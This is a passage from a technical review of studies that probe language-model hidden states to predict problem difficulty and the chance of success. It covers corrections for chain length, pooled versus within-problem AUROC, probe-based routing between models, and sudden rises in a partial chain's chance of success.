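Longer paths tend to be less direct for purely mechanical reasons. If every step went in a random direction, directness after T steps would be about 1/√T, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Hard problems usually lead to longer chains of thought, so their paths would look less direct even if difficulty had no other effect. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the following equation for each model and layer:

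directness = a + b × log(N) + remainder,

where N is the number of tokens in the chain, and a and b are constants. A positive remainder means that the path was more direct than usual for its length. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the remainder and the problem's difficulty.

Correcting for length reversed the result on code. For the reasoning models, the median correlation between directness and difficulty went from −0.73 to +0.41, so harder problems tended to have more direct paths after the correction. For the instruction-tuned models, the corrected median was −0.04. The two groups differed less on maths (+0.05 for the reasoning models and −0.11 for the instruction-tuned models) and hardly at all on satisfiability (+0.26 and +0.24). Reasoning training is therefore associated with a clear difference on code, but not across tasks in general.

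Linear probes on the last prompt token did not show the same difference. On code, they predicted difficulty about equally well in reasoning and instruction-tuned models, and probes on hidden states from the generation stage did worse in the reasoning models. One explanation is that both kinds of model have similar information about difficulty, but reasoning training changes how a model works on a hard problem, for example by teaching it to abandon a failing approach. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning models encode difficulty in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

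The text of the chains fits the first explanation. Three other language models labelled each sentence in the chains for coding problems. In the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the link between difficulty and directness was associated with changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, it was associated with checking the work instead. The labels and the paths come from the same chains, so this comparison can't show what causes the link.

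The size of the effect also depends on the correction. Across models, the results using 1/√N had a correlation of 0.96 with those using log(N). But the correlation with the log(N) results was about zero for a correction that also used the logarithm of directness, and −0.62 for one that compared problems within bands of similar length. The gap between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on code appeared under all four corrections, but its size varied, so the direction of that finding is more reliable than the figure of +0.41.

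The timing only partly supports the view that difficulty emerges during generation. On code, the link was already visible in the first tenth of the chain and stayed about the same after that. A tenth of a 10,000-token chain is still 1,000 tokens, so the model could have done a lot of work by then, but the early link is also consistent with information about difficulty from prefill changing how the model begins. When the researchers steered along the probe's difficulty direction, stronger steering did not produce larger changes in the paths. This is evidence against that direction being the cause, though other early information could still play a part. On maths, the link was weaker and seemed to build up more gradually.

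### Whether the signal changes as the model works

Diffusion language models also let researchers follow a signal over time, because they start with a reply made up entirely of masked (blank) tokens and fill them in over many steps, working on all positions together. Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained linear probes on two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, to predict whether the finished reply would be correct. They tested the probes at seven points of a 128-step process. At step 0, the model has processed the prompt but has not filled in any of the reply.

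| Task | AUROC at step 0 | Best AUROC at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data in JSON format | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The probes could already predict success better than chance from the prompt, and on three of the tasks their predictions improved by about 0.1 as the model generated the reply. Chiu and Liu attribute most of the signal at step 0 to the difficulty of the prompt. A probe on the last prompt token of Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary model that writes one token at a time, did about as well on most tasks. Much of the early signal can therefore be read from a model that doesn't write the reply.

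They also tested whether they could use the early signal to pick the best of several attempts. For each JSON problem, they started five replies with different random seeds, used the probe to score them at step 1, and completed only the one with the highest score. This did not improve results. But JSON is a weak test case because the signal grew least on that task. Repeating the test on school maths, at a later step, would better show whether the growing signal reflects the course of a particular attempt.

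The increase over time may also be partly due to the probe detecting wrong answers that are already there, because the model has filled in nearly the whole reply by the last steps. The hidden states do contain more than the reply's surface features, since a probe that used only features such as length and format did worse in seven of eight comparisons. But detecting a wrong answer is different from detecting a hard problem, because a model can also make mistakes on easy problems.

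Chiu and Liu say the build-up occurs only in diffusion models, not in ordinary models that generate a reply in a single pass. Their evidence for this contrast is thin because the probe they trained on an ordinary model used only the last prompt token. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of diffusion from the effect of repeated refinement in general.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues counts against the idea that difficulty information mainly appears during generation. They collected complete responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to maths problems of varying difficulty and kept the first 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each. They applied their DeepMath probe, which ranks problems well from the prompt alone, to each version. The estimated difficulty hardly changed from 0% to 75%, and problems labelled as harder kept their higher estimates. It fell clearly only at 100%. Lee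 and colleagues suggest that the model has solved the problem by then and so no longer faces much difficulty.

The probe's estimates did not separate easy from hard problems any better as the response went on. One might expect them to if most difficulty information arrived during the work. But the probe was trained to predict human difficulty labels, which don't change with how well an attempt is going. A good probe of this kind should therefore give a steady estimate, even if other parts of the hidden state record that the model is stuck or close to an answer.

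Averages over many responses can also hide changes within each one. In one example with a difficulty label of 9, the probe's estimate moved up and down around 9 from token to token. Across many attempts, some could become more promising and others less so while the average stayed flat.

The drop in the estimate at the end is hard to interpret because the last tokens of a finished response differ from earlier ones whether or not the answer is right. Comparing correct with incorrect responses would help. If the estimate falls because the model has solved the problem, it should fall less when the answer is wrong.

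## Whether the early signal tracks human difficulty or the model's own

A probe can predict a model's failures without measuring anything specific to that model, because models tend to fail the problems that people find hard. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings from the maths site Art of Problem Solving with the average accuracy of a group of language models, and found a Spearman correlation of −0.52. If a probe captured only human difficulty, with a correlation of 0.85 and errors unrelated to the models, its predictions would still correlate with model difficulty at about 0.85 × 0.52 = 0.44.

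A probe might also capture which problems are hard for language models in general. Li and colleagues found that models' stated difficulty ratings agreed more with each other than with students' results. To show that a model represents its own chance of success, researchers have to rule out both human difficulty and this shared model difficulty as explanations for the probe's results.

### Two labels for the same problems

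Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes to predict how hard the same contest problems are for humans and for models. They took the students' IRT scores for the AMC problems from Easy2Hard-Bench and measured each model's success rate themselves. They trained the probes on 640 problems, used another 160 to choose the layer, token position and penalty on large weights, and tested the chosen probe once on 2,975 more. So the choice of layer could not inflate the results, whereas it could in the earlier 60-model study.

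One of the two text-only baselines uses the number of words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, represents a question by its words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that question but rare in the others. The table gives the Spearman correlations. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort, and higher settings generally produce longer chains of thought.

| Label and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
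|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success rate: linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate: TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success rate: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

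The probes predict human difficulty much better than they predict the model's success rate, but so do word frequencies. Predictions from word frequencies alone have a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty. One possible reason is that the problems come from six contests of very different levels, as Ding and colleagues describe, and a problem's wording may reveal which contest it came from. Testing the probes within a single contest would remove that clue.

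The hidden states improve on word frequencies more when predicting the model's own success than when predicting human difficulty. The probe's correlation exceeds that of TF-IDF by 0.15 to 0.19 for success rates and by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty. These gains are not perfectly comparable, since a correlation of 0.74 is harder to improve on than one of 0.42. Still, the lower correlations for success rates don't mean that the hidden states contain little information about the model's chances of success beyond what the wording provides.

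Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the students' IRT scores to predict whether GPT-OSS would get each problem right by majority vote, where the most common of its five answers counts as its answer. The probe trained on the model's own results predicted this better than the IRT scores did at all three effort levels. As effort increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. A probe that captured only human difficulty could not predict better than the human scores, so these probes must also capture something else. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* counts the study among the few on outcome probes that control for problem difficulty even partly.

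However, the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on this model's results and could learn which kinds of problem the model fails. If GPT-OSS were unusually weak at geometry, a probe that only detected geometry could beat the IRT scores. TF-IDF is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same results. Its AUROCs on the AMC problems were 0.69, 0.65 and 0.63 at low, medium and high effort, against 0.79, 0.74 and 0.69 for the probe. The hidden states therefore improve prediction beyond what TF-IDF gets from the words, but this could be because they better represent the problem's topic and structure, rather than the model's ability to solve it.

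### Why more reasoning seems to weaken the signal

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes GPT-OSS-20B's chance of success harder to predict from its early hidden states. From low to high reasoning effort, the model's majority-vote success on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

There are at least three possible causes. A more accurate model leaves fewer failures for the probe to learn from. The signal could still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Or the outcome may depend more on what happens during a long chain of thought, so no probe on the prompt could predict it well.

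The two headline figures also cover different problems. The success rates are for MATH, a large collection of competition problems, while the AUROC is an average over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The separate results look quite different:

| Dataset | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
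| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

On MATH, the probe did as well at high effort as at low. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model solved 28 of the 30 problems at high effort. Pairing each of the two failures with each of the 28 successes makes 56 pairs, and the probe put 21 of them in the right order, which gives the AUROC of 0.375. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

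AIME also accounts for the apparent evidence that the signal becomes non-linear. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a small neural network as a non-linear probe, and at high effort its average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. But the network did better only on AIME (0.86 against 0.38), and did worse on MATH (0.82 against 0.86) and GSM8K (0.61 against 0.68). Its correlation on the AMC success rates at high effort was also lower than the linear probe's (0.11 against 0.40).

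A different experiment suggests that the signal is still present and linear on GSM8K. A probe trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K hardly declined, with AUROCs of 0.71, 0.73 and 0.69 at low, medium and high effort. At medium effort it beat the probe trained on GSM8K, which scored 0.63. The GSM8K probe had scored 0.92 on the problems used to choose its layer and position, which suggests that the choice fitted chance patterns. The fall on GSM8K may therefore reflect how well a probe can learn the signal from its training problems, rather than a loss of information in the hidden states.

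The fall on AMC is harder to dismiss because the test set is large, but the probe again had fewer failures to learn from. GPT-OSS solved 60% of the AMC problems at low effort and 84% at high effort. At those rates, the 640 training problems would contain about 250 failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort. TF-IDF also got worse, even though the wording of the questions didn't change, so at least part of the decline must come from the labels.

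The correlation with success rates on AMC also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, and here ties among the labels matter. If every problem were simply right or wrong, with a share p right, a probe that gave each problem a different score would have

Spearman correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p)).

A perfect probe would have a correlation of 0.85 at low effort, where p is 0.60, and 0.64 at high effort, where p is 0.84. The labels give all solved problems the same value while the probe ranks them, and this mismatch grows as the model solves more problems. These limits are only a rough guide because the actual labels can take six values, from zero to five correct attempts.

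The same formula also gives reason to doubt the study's conclusion that right-or-wrong outcomes are easier to predict than success rates. That conclusion compares AUROCs, for which chance is 0.5, with correlations, for which chance is 0. When the AUROCs on AMC are converted to correlations, they are about 0.50, 0.34 and 0.24 for the three effort levels, all lower than the correlations with success rates.

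There is better evidence of a weaker signal in a model trained specifically to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS at medium effort both solved 91.4% of the MATH problems by majority vote, so the number of failures cannot explain why the probe on the DeepSeek model had an AUROC of only 0.74, compared with 0.84 for GPT-OSS. Probes on two other versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one tuned for maths and one for following instructions, scored 0.85 and 0.84.

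The DeepSeek model's success may depend more on what happens during each attempt, or its early hidden states may contain less information about its chances of success. Researchers could test the first explanation by sampling many answers to each problem. If the model solves many problems in some attempts but not in others, even a perfect estimate of its chances would leave many individual outcomes unpredictable.

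### Coding tasks

Predictions based on word frequencies came closer to matching the probes' performance on code. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the probes on 341 LiveCodeBench tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of five attempts passed.

| Model | Tasks solved | Linear probe (AUROC) | TF-IDF (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
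| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 77% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 77% | 0.67 | 0.64 |

TF-IDF did slightly better than the probe for the DeepSeek model. The probe did better by 0.03 to 0.06 for the other models, but with so few tasks, those leads could be partly due to chance.

The two models that solved the fewest tasks had the highest AUROCs. Their probes only had to identify the small share of tasks they could solve, which are probably easy for most models and people. These results also weaken the earlier LiveCodeBench finding for Qwen3-4B, because that experiment did not control for the words in the prompt.

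### Choosing which model should answer

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DeepSeek model, or GPT-OSS-20B at one of its three effort levels. For each option, the router computes

score = p − λc,

where p is the chance of success predicted by that option's own probe, c is its typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The option with the highest score answers the problem. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.90 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ at 0.1, their scores are 0.89 and 0.85, so the cheap model answers.

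On MATH, the router at one setting solved 92.1% of the problems for $12.56, about 70% less than the $40.00 GPT-OSS needed to solve 92.0% at high effort. However, GPT-OSS at medium effort solved 91.4% for $11.78, so most of the saving comes from not using high effort on every problem, which requires no probe. Compared with medium effort, the router solved about 35 more of the 5,000 problems and cost 7% more.

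The cost results on the other datasets are no better evidence. On AIME 2025, the router matched the best option at 37% lower cost, but the dataset has only 30 problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone solved 94.5%, and the router matched that accuracy at a slightly higher cost.

The router's results with λ set to 0 are better evidence that the probes contain information about particular models. At this setting, the router ignores cost and picks the option with the highest predicted chance of success. It solved 93.1% of the MATH problems, 1.1 percentage points more than high-effort GPT-OSS. It could not have gained anything by choosing other options if the probes ranked problems only on a common scale and high effort was the best option at every level of difficulty. But the probes may have learned only that certain options do better on certain topics, so the gain does not show that a model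 can detect its own limits.

A router can also use hidden states from a model that does not answer the problem. In *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction*, Zhao, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the hidden states of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model s1.1-32B to predict whether each of eight models would solve a problem. Their router then chose the weakest available model whose predicted chance of success was above a threshold. It matched the accuracy of s1.1-32B with about two-thirds of the computation, and hidden states from an 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

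Seven of the eight predictions were about other models, so self-perception cannot explain them. Zhao and colleagues compared their router only with single models and random assignment, not with a predictor trained on the text. Their 3,136 problems included 1,319 from GSM8K and 675 from a collection of olympiad problems, so a predictor might have done fairly well just by identifying which of these sources a problem came from.

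Researchers could test for self-knowledge directly by training two probes to predict one model's failures, one on that model's hidden states and one on those of another model of similar ability. If the probes did equally well, the signal would be information about the problem that any capable model can extract. If the probe on the model's own hidden states did better, even after controlling for topic, that would be evidence of information specific to that model.

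### Changes during reinforcement learning

Training changes what a model can solve but not the students' results, so it might separate human difficulty from the model's own. Lugoloobi and Russell tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 problems from the harder levels of MATH. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

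After each step, the researchers trained new probes on the current version of the model. The probes for the AMC problems, whose difficulty labels came from students, held steady or improved, especially in the middle layers. The probes for GSM8K, whose labels came from other language models, got worse in the early and middle layers, in some cases by half.

Both probe quality and accuracy change over training, so they could be correlated even if neither affected the other. Lugoloobi and Russell therefore removed the linear trend over training steps from each and compared what was left. Better AMC probes were still associated with higher accuracy (p < 0.001), and better GSM8K probes with lower accuracy (p = 0.022). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because successive versions of a model are very similar and the comparison covers only one training run.

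Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens the model's representation of human difficulty and weakens its representation of model-derived difficulty. But the human labels come from AMC competition problems, and the model-derived labels come from GSM8K's simpler word problems. Some of the competition problems in MATH also appear in the AMC set, so training on competition maths could improve the model's representation of similar problems whatever the source of their labels.

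The GSM8K labels are also a poor measure of how hard the problems are for Qwen, since they do not change as the model learns. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026), which proposes a way to choose problems during reinforcement learning, instead treats a model's success rate on each problem as drifting with every update, and drifting more when the update is larger. The labels do not clearly differ from human judgement either. When Ding and colleagues asked people which of two GSM8K problems was harder, the majority choices mostly agreed with the labels.

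A cleaner experiment would use the AMC problems to measure both human difficulty and the model's own. After each training step, researchers could measure the current model's success rate on every problem, then train one probe on those rates and another on the students' IRT scores.

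## Whether probes predict an attempt or only recognise the problem

A model that attempts the same problem ten times may succeed in some attempts and fail in others. A probe that predicts success could use information about the problem, such as how often this model solves it, or about the particular attempt, such as whether the model has started with a good method. Most studies test their probes on many problems at once, and a probe can do well on such a test just by recognising the hard problems. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut argues that a high score on such a test is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the probe can predict how a particular attempt will go.

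Bulut aims this objection mainly at an experiment in David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. The experiment used 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. A linear probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens of the chain of thought predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. David concludes that models assess their own chances of success within a few tokens.

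The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the models made only one attempt at each problem. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a score based only on whether a problem was in the easy or hard group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, and each group still mixes two levels and many topics. David compared the probe with the chain's length and the entropy of the next token, but not with a predictor that used only the question. Also, 566 of the 1,500 chains reached the 512-token limit, so some failures may be unfinished answers.

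### Pairs from the same problem and pairs from different problems

AUROC compares every success with every failure. Some of these pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems. Let λ be the share that come from the same problem. The within-problem AUROC is the fraction of same-problem pairs in which the success has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The between-problem AUROC is the same fraction for pairs from different problems. If there are N pairs, the number in the right order is

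λN × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ)N × between-problem AUROC.

Dividing by N gives the AUROC for all pairs together:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC.

Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each, and solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. In 18 of them, both attempts are at the same problem (nine pairs for each problem), so λ is 0.18. Of the other 82 pairs, 81 match a success on the easy problem with a failure on the hard one, and one matches the success on the hard problem with the failure on the easy one.

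Now take a score that depends only on the problem and is higher for the easy one. All same-problem pairs are ties, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. The score gets 81 of the other 82 pairs right, so

pooled AUROC = 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.

The pooled AUROC of 0.90 looks excellent, but the probe does no better than chance at predicting which attempts at the same problem will succeed. Raising the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the pooled AUROC only to about 0.92. With one attempt per problem, as in David's experiment, λ is 0 and the within-problem AUROC has no effect on the pooled AUROC.

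Pooling results across agents can also mislead. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) examines predictions of success that combine an AI agent's ability with a task's difficulty. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, presumably because stronger agents succeed more often.

The decomposition also shows that the objection doesn't affect the claim that prefill represents difficulty, since that claim is about problems rather than individual attempts. All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt, so they have the same hidden states at the end of prefill. A pre-generation signal therefore always has a within-problem AUROC of 0.5, however accurate it is. The right test is whether a probe can rank different problems. The probes for human difficulty and for models' success rates passed that test, though this doesn't show what they rely on.

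### What the first tokens add

Bulut first measured how well difficulty alone can predict success, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 answers to 91,573 maths problems. Each answer's score was the success rate of the other answers to the same problem. The score is calculated without using the question or the chain of thought, and for 92% of the problems it comes from only one other answer. Its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same method reached 0.917 with 256 answers per question from Llama-3.3-70B.

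These figures show that difficulty could explain the published results, but they don't establish that it does. A probe has no access to the outcomes of other attempts, so it may not be able to estimate difficulty this well.

Bulut therefore rebuilt David's probe with data that allow a within-problem test, which compares several attempts at the same problem. The data contain 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the text of these attempts through a compressed version of the model to recover the hidden states. The pooled test used eight attempts per problem, and the within-problem test used all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The table gives some of the results, with 95% intervals.

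| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919) | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| 8 | 0.678 (0.503 to 0.835) | 0.481 (0.461 to 0.502) |
| 16 | 0.586 (0.461 to 0.706) | 0.495 (0.467 to 0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 (0.422 to 0.702) | 0.525 (0.494 to 0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 (0.425 to 0.664) | 0.515 (0.491 to 0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 (0.428 to 0.656) | 0.497 (0.468 to 0.526) |

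After four tokens, the pooled AUROC is close to David's 0.84, but the probe does no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same problem. It does no better than chance at any of the ten points Bulut tested. The within-problem figures give more weight to problems with more failures. Weighting by the number of pairs instead gives 0.515 after four tokens, which is also consistent with chance.

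Bulut also concludes from the fall in the pooled AUROC that the hidden states contain an echo of the prompt that fades as the model writes, but this is less certain. David's probe stayed near 0.8 for about the first hundred tokens, and the difficulty estimates of Lee and colleagues hardly changed during the first three-quarters of a response. Bulut's probe was trained on only 128 problems, so it may have missed a difficulty signal that was still there.

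A probe trained on a mixture of problems might also learn to detect difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut tested for this after seeing the main results. In one of the checks, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes whatever all attempts at a problem have in common. The within-problem AUROC was still near chance, at 0.490, after four tokens, but reached 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) after 32 tokens and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

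The other check trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Three of the probes stood out after four tokens, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. To test whether luck could explain these scores, Bulut shuffled the labels, and the best of the 22 probes never exceeded 0.76. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with little reasoning. The first tokens can therefore reveal that an attempt is going wrong, but they did so for few of the failures in this experiment.

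Bulut also ran a pre-registered test, fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the results. The test used new attempts by two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. A baseline predicted whether an attempt would succeed from the problem's human difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text and which model was answering. A second predictor added fifteen summary statistics from the first 512 tokens, including the model's average uncertainty about the next token and how much its hidden states changed from one token to the next.

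On the 17 test problems, the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026. The 95% interval ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so it did not exclude zero, as the criterion required. When the researcher used the same signals to predict whether a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens would usually succeed, the AUROC fell by 0.090 (−0.213 to +0.033).

This test is weak evidence that early signals add nothing. It had only 33 attempts, and its interval includes a substantial gain. The baseline already ranked Gemma's 16 attempts perfectly, so the early signals could not improve on it. For Ministral, they raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76. The fifteen summaries also leave out most of what the hidden states contain. Bulut accepts that failing to detect a gain does not prove there is none.

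The within-problem results on the 22 problems are more informative because their intervals are narrow, although they cover one model, one subject and one probe design. They remove the main support for the claim that a model assesses its own attempt within a few tokens. A probe can match David's pooled result with almost no information about the attempt, so researchers who make this claim need to show that a probe can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

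### Sudden insights and the token budget

If the first tokens say little about how an attempt will end, the outcome may depend on what happens later in the chain. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured this with a quantity they call the potential of a partial chain:

potential after t tokens = chance of a correct answer, given the prompt and the first t tokens of the chain.

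This potential is Zhu and colleagues' value V with γ equal to 1. Bachmann and colleagues estimated it by cutting the chain at a given point, sampling 128 continuations and counting how many reached the correct answer, rather than by training a network to estimate it from hidden states. If the cut comes before the first token, the potential is the model's usual success rate on the problem.

A single useful idea can raise the potential sharply. For example, finding the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 by hand looks laborious, but the calculation is short for anyone who notices that

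n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

With n = 28, the root is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869.

Bachmann and colleagues looked for such moments in correct chains on problems the model did not always solve. They divided each chain into 20 parts and counted an insight when the potential rose by at least 40 percentage points from one part to the next. They left out the last two steps because a rise there often comes from a lucky guess. On the 2024 AIME, between 36% (Qwen3-32B) and 62% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the correct chains contained an insight. On MATH-500, the figures for six models ranged from 19% to 30%. The standard error of each estimate is at most about 4 points, so sampling error can't explain rises this large.

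Some rise in potential is inevitable because the study selected correct chains. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the potential of a correct chain has to climb from 10% to nearly 100%. The study found that much of this climb often happens in a single step. The potential also fell by at least 30 percentage points at least once in 5% to 41% of the correct AIME chains, often because the model tried an approach that led nowhere. Some steep rises would surprise a human reader. In one of Qwen2.5-7B's chains, the last large rise came from simple arithmetic that the model usually gets wrong.

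Bulut objects to experiments that give every continuation the same number of tokens. Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens, all equally easy to write, and each continuation is limited to 1,000. Continuations will fail until the chain contains 2,000 tokens and then suddenly succeed. This jump shows only that the remaining work now fits within the limit, though it could be mistaken for an insight.

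The remedy is to compare the partial chain with a fresh start that has the same total number of tokens:

advantage = success rate after t tokens, with B more allowed − success rate of a fresh start with t + B tokens.

In the example, the fresh start gets 3,000 tokens and also succeeds, so the partial chain has no advantage.

Bulut applied this control to 89 MATH problems and the same two small models, giving 178 cases. Each continuation could use up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning. A case counted as a true breakthrough if continuations from some point succeeded at least 75% of the time, the advantage was at least 50 points, and a fresh start with 4,096 tokens usually failed. Only one case met all three criteria.

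That count may understate how common breakthroughs are. In 84 cases no lasting success appeared, and in another 43 it appeared within the first 16 tokens, so a later breakthrough could show up in only 51 cases. The 50-point margin is also strict. Three cases passed it, compared with seven at a 25-point margin. A fresh start of 4,096 tokens could also solve two of those three.

Some long chains succeeded only near their end. In the nine such cases that allowed an exact comparison, continuing the chain always beat a fresh start, by a median of 31 points. But in most of these long-chain cases, a fresh start with a larger budget did equally well. Bulut concludes that a long chain mainly lets the model reach a solution with fewer tokens, rather than reach one it could not otherwise find.

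Bulut's control does not overturn the results on potential. Bachmann and colleagues reduced each continuation's token limit by the length of the partial chain, keeping the total at about 32,000 tokens. The potential at the start of a chain is therefore the success rate of a fresh start with the same total budget, and extra tokens cannot explain a rise above it. In a fresh start that succeeds, the model may also have found the same insight again, so Bulut's test can show that a particular piece of written reasoning was replaceable, but not that the model solved the problem without an insight.

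Both studies suggest that an attempt can often still succeed or fail well into the chain. Bulut took 148 partial chains from which one, two or three of four continuations had succeeded, and ran four more from each. For 55 of the chains, three to five of the eight continuations in total were correct. This unpredictability helps explain why probes that read only the first few tokens are poor at predicting which attempts at the same problem will succeed.

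### A signal between two answers to the same question

Probes are better at telling apart attempts at the same problem once the attempts are complete. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained probes on finished programs by six diffusion models and compared attempts at the same task. The best within-problem AUROCs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. For one model, DiffuCoder-7B, a probe also detected, with an AUROC of 0.67, small changes that made a program wrong, such as replacing "<" with "<=".

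In a separate comparison on 95 attempts at 19 tasks, a score based on the entropy of DiffuCoder's output probabilities was about as informative as its probe (0.838 against 0.842). Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same results they reported, so the probes' figures are probably a little high. The probes also recognise mistakes in finished programs, which is different from predicting them.

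The best evidence for an early signal about the attempt comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model received artificial logic questions, each with a few facts and rules, and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. It wrote four answers to each question, and the probe used hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply. Kirin excluded replies in which a text search found an answer within those 48 tokens.

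On the first 599 questions, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Much of this lead came from differences in difficulty between the questions. Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 new questions and added features of the question to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the 95% interval for that gain included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

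Kirin tested the probe on 73 pairs of answers from the new questions. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, so difficulty cannot explain a difference in their scores. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs (64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. A later check of the probe on all 237 such pairs gave 71%. Both probe results are well above chance, unlike most of Bulut's.

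The probe seems to detect answers in which the model is about to reach a conclusion too soon. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Bulut similarly found very short failed attempts on two MATH problems.

A simple classifier that used only the words and characters of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe. The probe's result is therefore good evidence that the start of an answer can reveal something about how it will end, but not that the hidden states contain an assessment that is absent from the text. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so any difference between them must have appeared after prefill.

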